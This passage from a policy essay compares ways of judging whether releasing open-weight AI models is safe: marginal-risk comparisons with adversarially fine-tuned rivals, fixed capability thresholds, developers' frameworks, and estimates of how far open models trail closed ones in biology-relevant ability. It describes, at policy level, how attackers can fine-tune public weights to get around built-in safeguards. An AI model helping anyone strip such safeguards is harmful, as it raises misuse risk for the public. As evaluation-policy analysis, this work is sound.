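OpenAI compared an altered gpt-oss with unaltered rivals, which can make the new model look stronger than it would in an equal comparison. In another invented example, a rival scores 60 as released and would score 70 after adversarial fine-tuning, while the new model scores 58 and 68. The new model is 2 points weaker on equal terms, but appears 8 points stronger if the developer alters only its own model.

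Comparing a fine-tuned new model with unaltered public models overstates the new model's marginal risk, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release it. If the fine-tuned model still doesn't outperform an unaltered rival, the developer has good evidence that releasing it would add little risk. If it does, the result is ambiguous, because the lead may come entirely from the fine-tuning.

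The same comparison understates the danger of the models already public. If the danger line in the example is at 65, an attacker could already push the rival past it, even though its published score of 60 is below the line. A developer that assesses only marginal risk has little reason to check whether this is possible. OpenAI made a partial attempt by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial service apparently based on R1, to estimate what an open model could gain from web browsing.

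Comparing released versions with each other, as Reflection and Meta did, avoids this imbalance but can still overstate or understate the new model's relative risk, because one model may refuse more questions than another or learn more from the same further training. Comparing an unaltered new model with an altered rival would be worst, because it would make the new model look safer than it is.

The obvious solution is to fine-tune the strongest public models in the same way as the new model, and it would be cheaper for one organisation to do this for everybody. A government body such as CAISI or the UK's AISI could fine-tune the best public model, keep the altered weights private and publish the scores as a baseline for developers.

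### Would a fixed threshold be better?

A developer using a fixed absolute threshold decides in advance how much danger is unacceptable, and keeps the same limit when competitors release better models. In the first example, such a threshold would have stopped the seventh model. OpenAI's High capability threshold is close to this, since it compares a model with the tools of 2021. Meta's original critical level was nearly the opposite, because it depended on whether a model "uniquely enables" an attack. If two companies publish equally dangerous models, neither meets that condition, because the attacker could have used the other.

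The main problem with a fixed threshold is that it binds only the developers who accept it. If nine companies withhold models that reach the threshold and a tenth publishes its own, the capability is public anyway. The nine have given up the benefits of their own releases, and users may move to the tenth company's model, which may have the weakest safeguards. The nine may at least have delayed the capability and kept some variants of it out of circulation. But they can't prevent the release on their own, and they give up more the longer they hold back.

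OpenAI's framework, as Williams and colleagues quote it, allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High-capability model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are reasonable for a closed model but would be much harder to meet for an open one, because once an attacker had altered both models, the safeguards in OpenAI's weights might protect no better than the other developer's.

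A fixed threshold also doesn't make uplift easier to measure, and society's defences may improve enough to justify changing the threshold. But a developer could set a date for reviewing it and publish the reasons for any change, instead of letting it rise automatically with each competitor's release.

The two approaches work best together. A developer could use the fixed threshold to decide whether a model might be too dangerous to publish, and marginal risk to decide how much caution a model below the threshold needs. For a model above the threshold, the existence of a similar public model would be a reason to seek a collective response, but would not be enough to justify publishing another. Anthropic's policy, as of October 2025, partly took this approach. It allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, but also committed the company to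 pressing the US government for regulation. Only governments can impose a threshold on unwilling developers, and no single government can do so worldwide.

### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models affects how long this reasoning remains relevant. Raschka (2026) published an estimate of the gap on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open-weight model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability.

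| Model | Gap when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest open-weight model on this index, and Ergo is the strongest American one. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared since its release on 4 November.

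Other estimates are broadly similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's average of about four months. The gap can vary by subject, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one for hacking. None of these estimates measures biology, where the gap could be shorter or longer. They also count only closed models that had been released, and companies may have had better ones in private.

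In July 2025, ChatGPT Agent became the first closed model that OpenAI treated as High in biology. Even if open models lag closed ones by a full year, they would have reached its general level by July 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a score that no public closed model had reached before September 2026, so it should be ahead of the three GPT-5.6 models in general ability. OpenAI treated all three as High in July 2026.

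This doesn't prove that a High-capability model is already available to download. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, and OpenAI has sometimes treated models as High because it couldn't rule out that they were. But biology test results also suggest that such a model may be available. Kimi K3 and Beam both beat the expert scores on all four SecureBio tests where GPT-5.5 had done so in April. It would be unwise to assume that open models are still safely below the High threshold without using adversarial fine-tuning to check.

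A short gap between open and closed models also weakens one proposal for using marginal risk. Tse and colleagues would set precautions by comparison with the best closed models, with lighter measures for open models well below them. That made sense when the best closed models were themselves below High. Once those models are well above High, an open model can trail them by six months and still be dangerous, so the size of the gap no longer shows whether light measures are enough.

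For closed developers, the gap is roughly how long their deployment safeguards can keep a new capability from people who would misuse it. Two to six months is long enough to warn governments and DNA companies, but too short to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. Once one open-weight model reaches High, every later model of similar ability will pass a test of marginal risk. The test would then restrain only developers whose models were significantly better than the most dangerous one already public.
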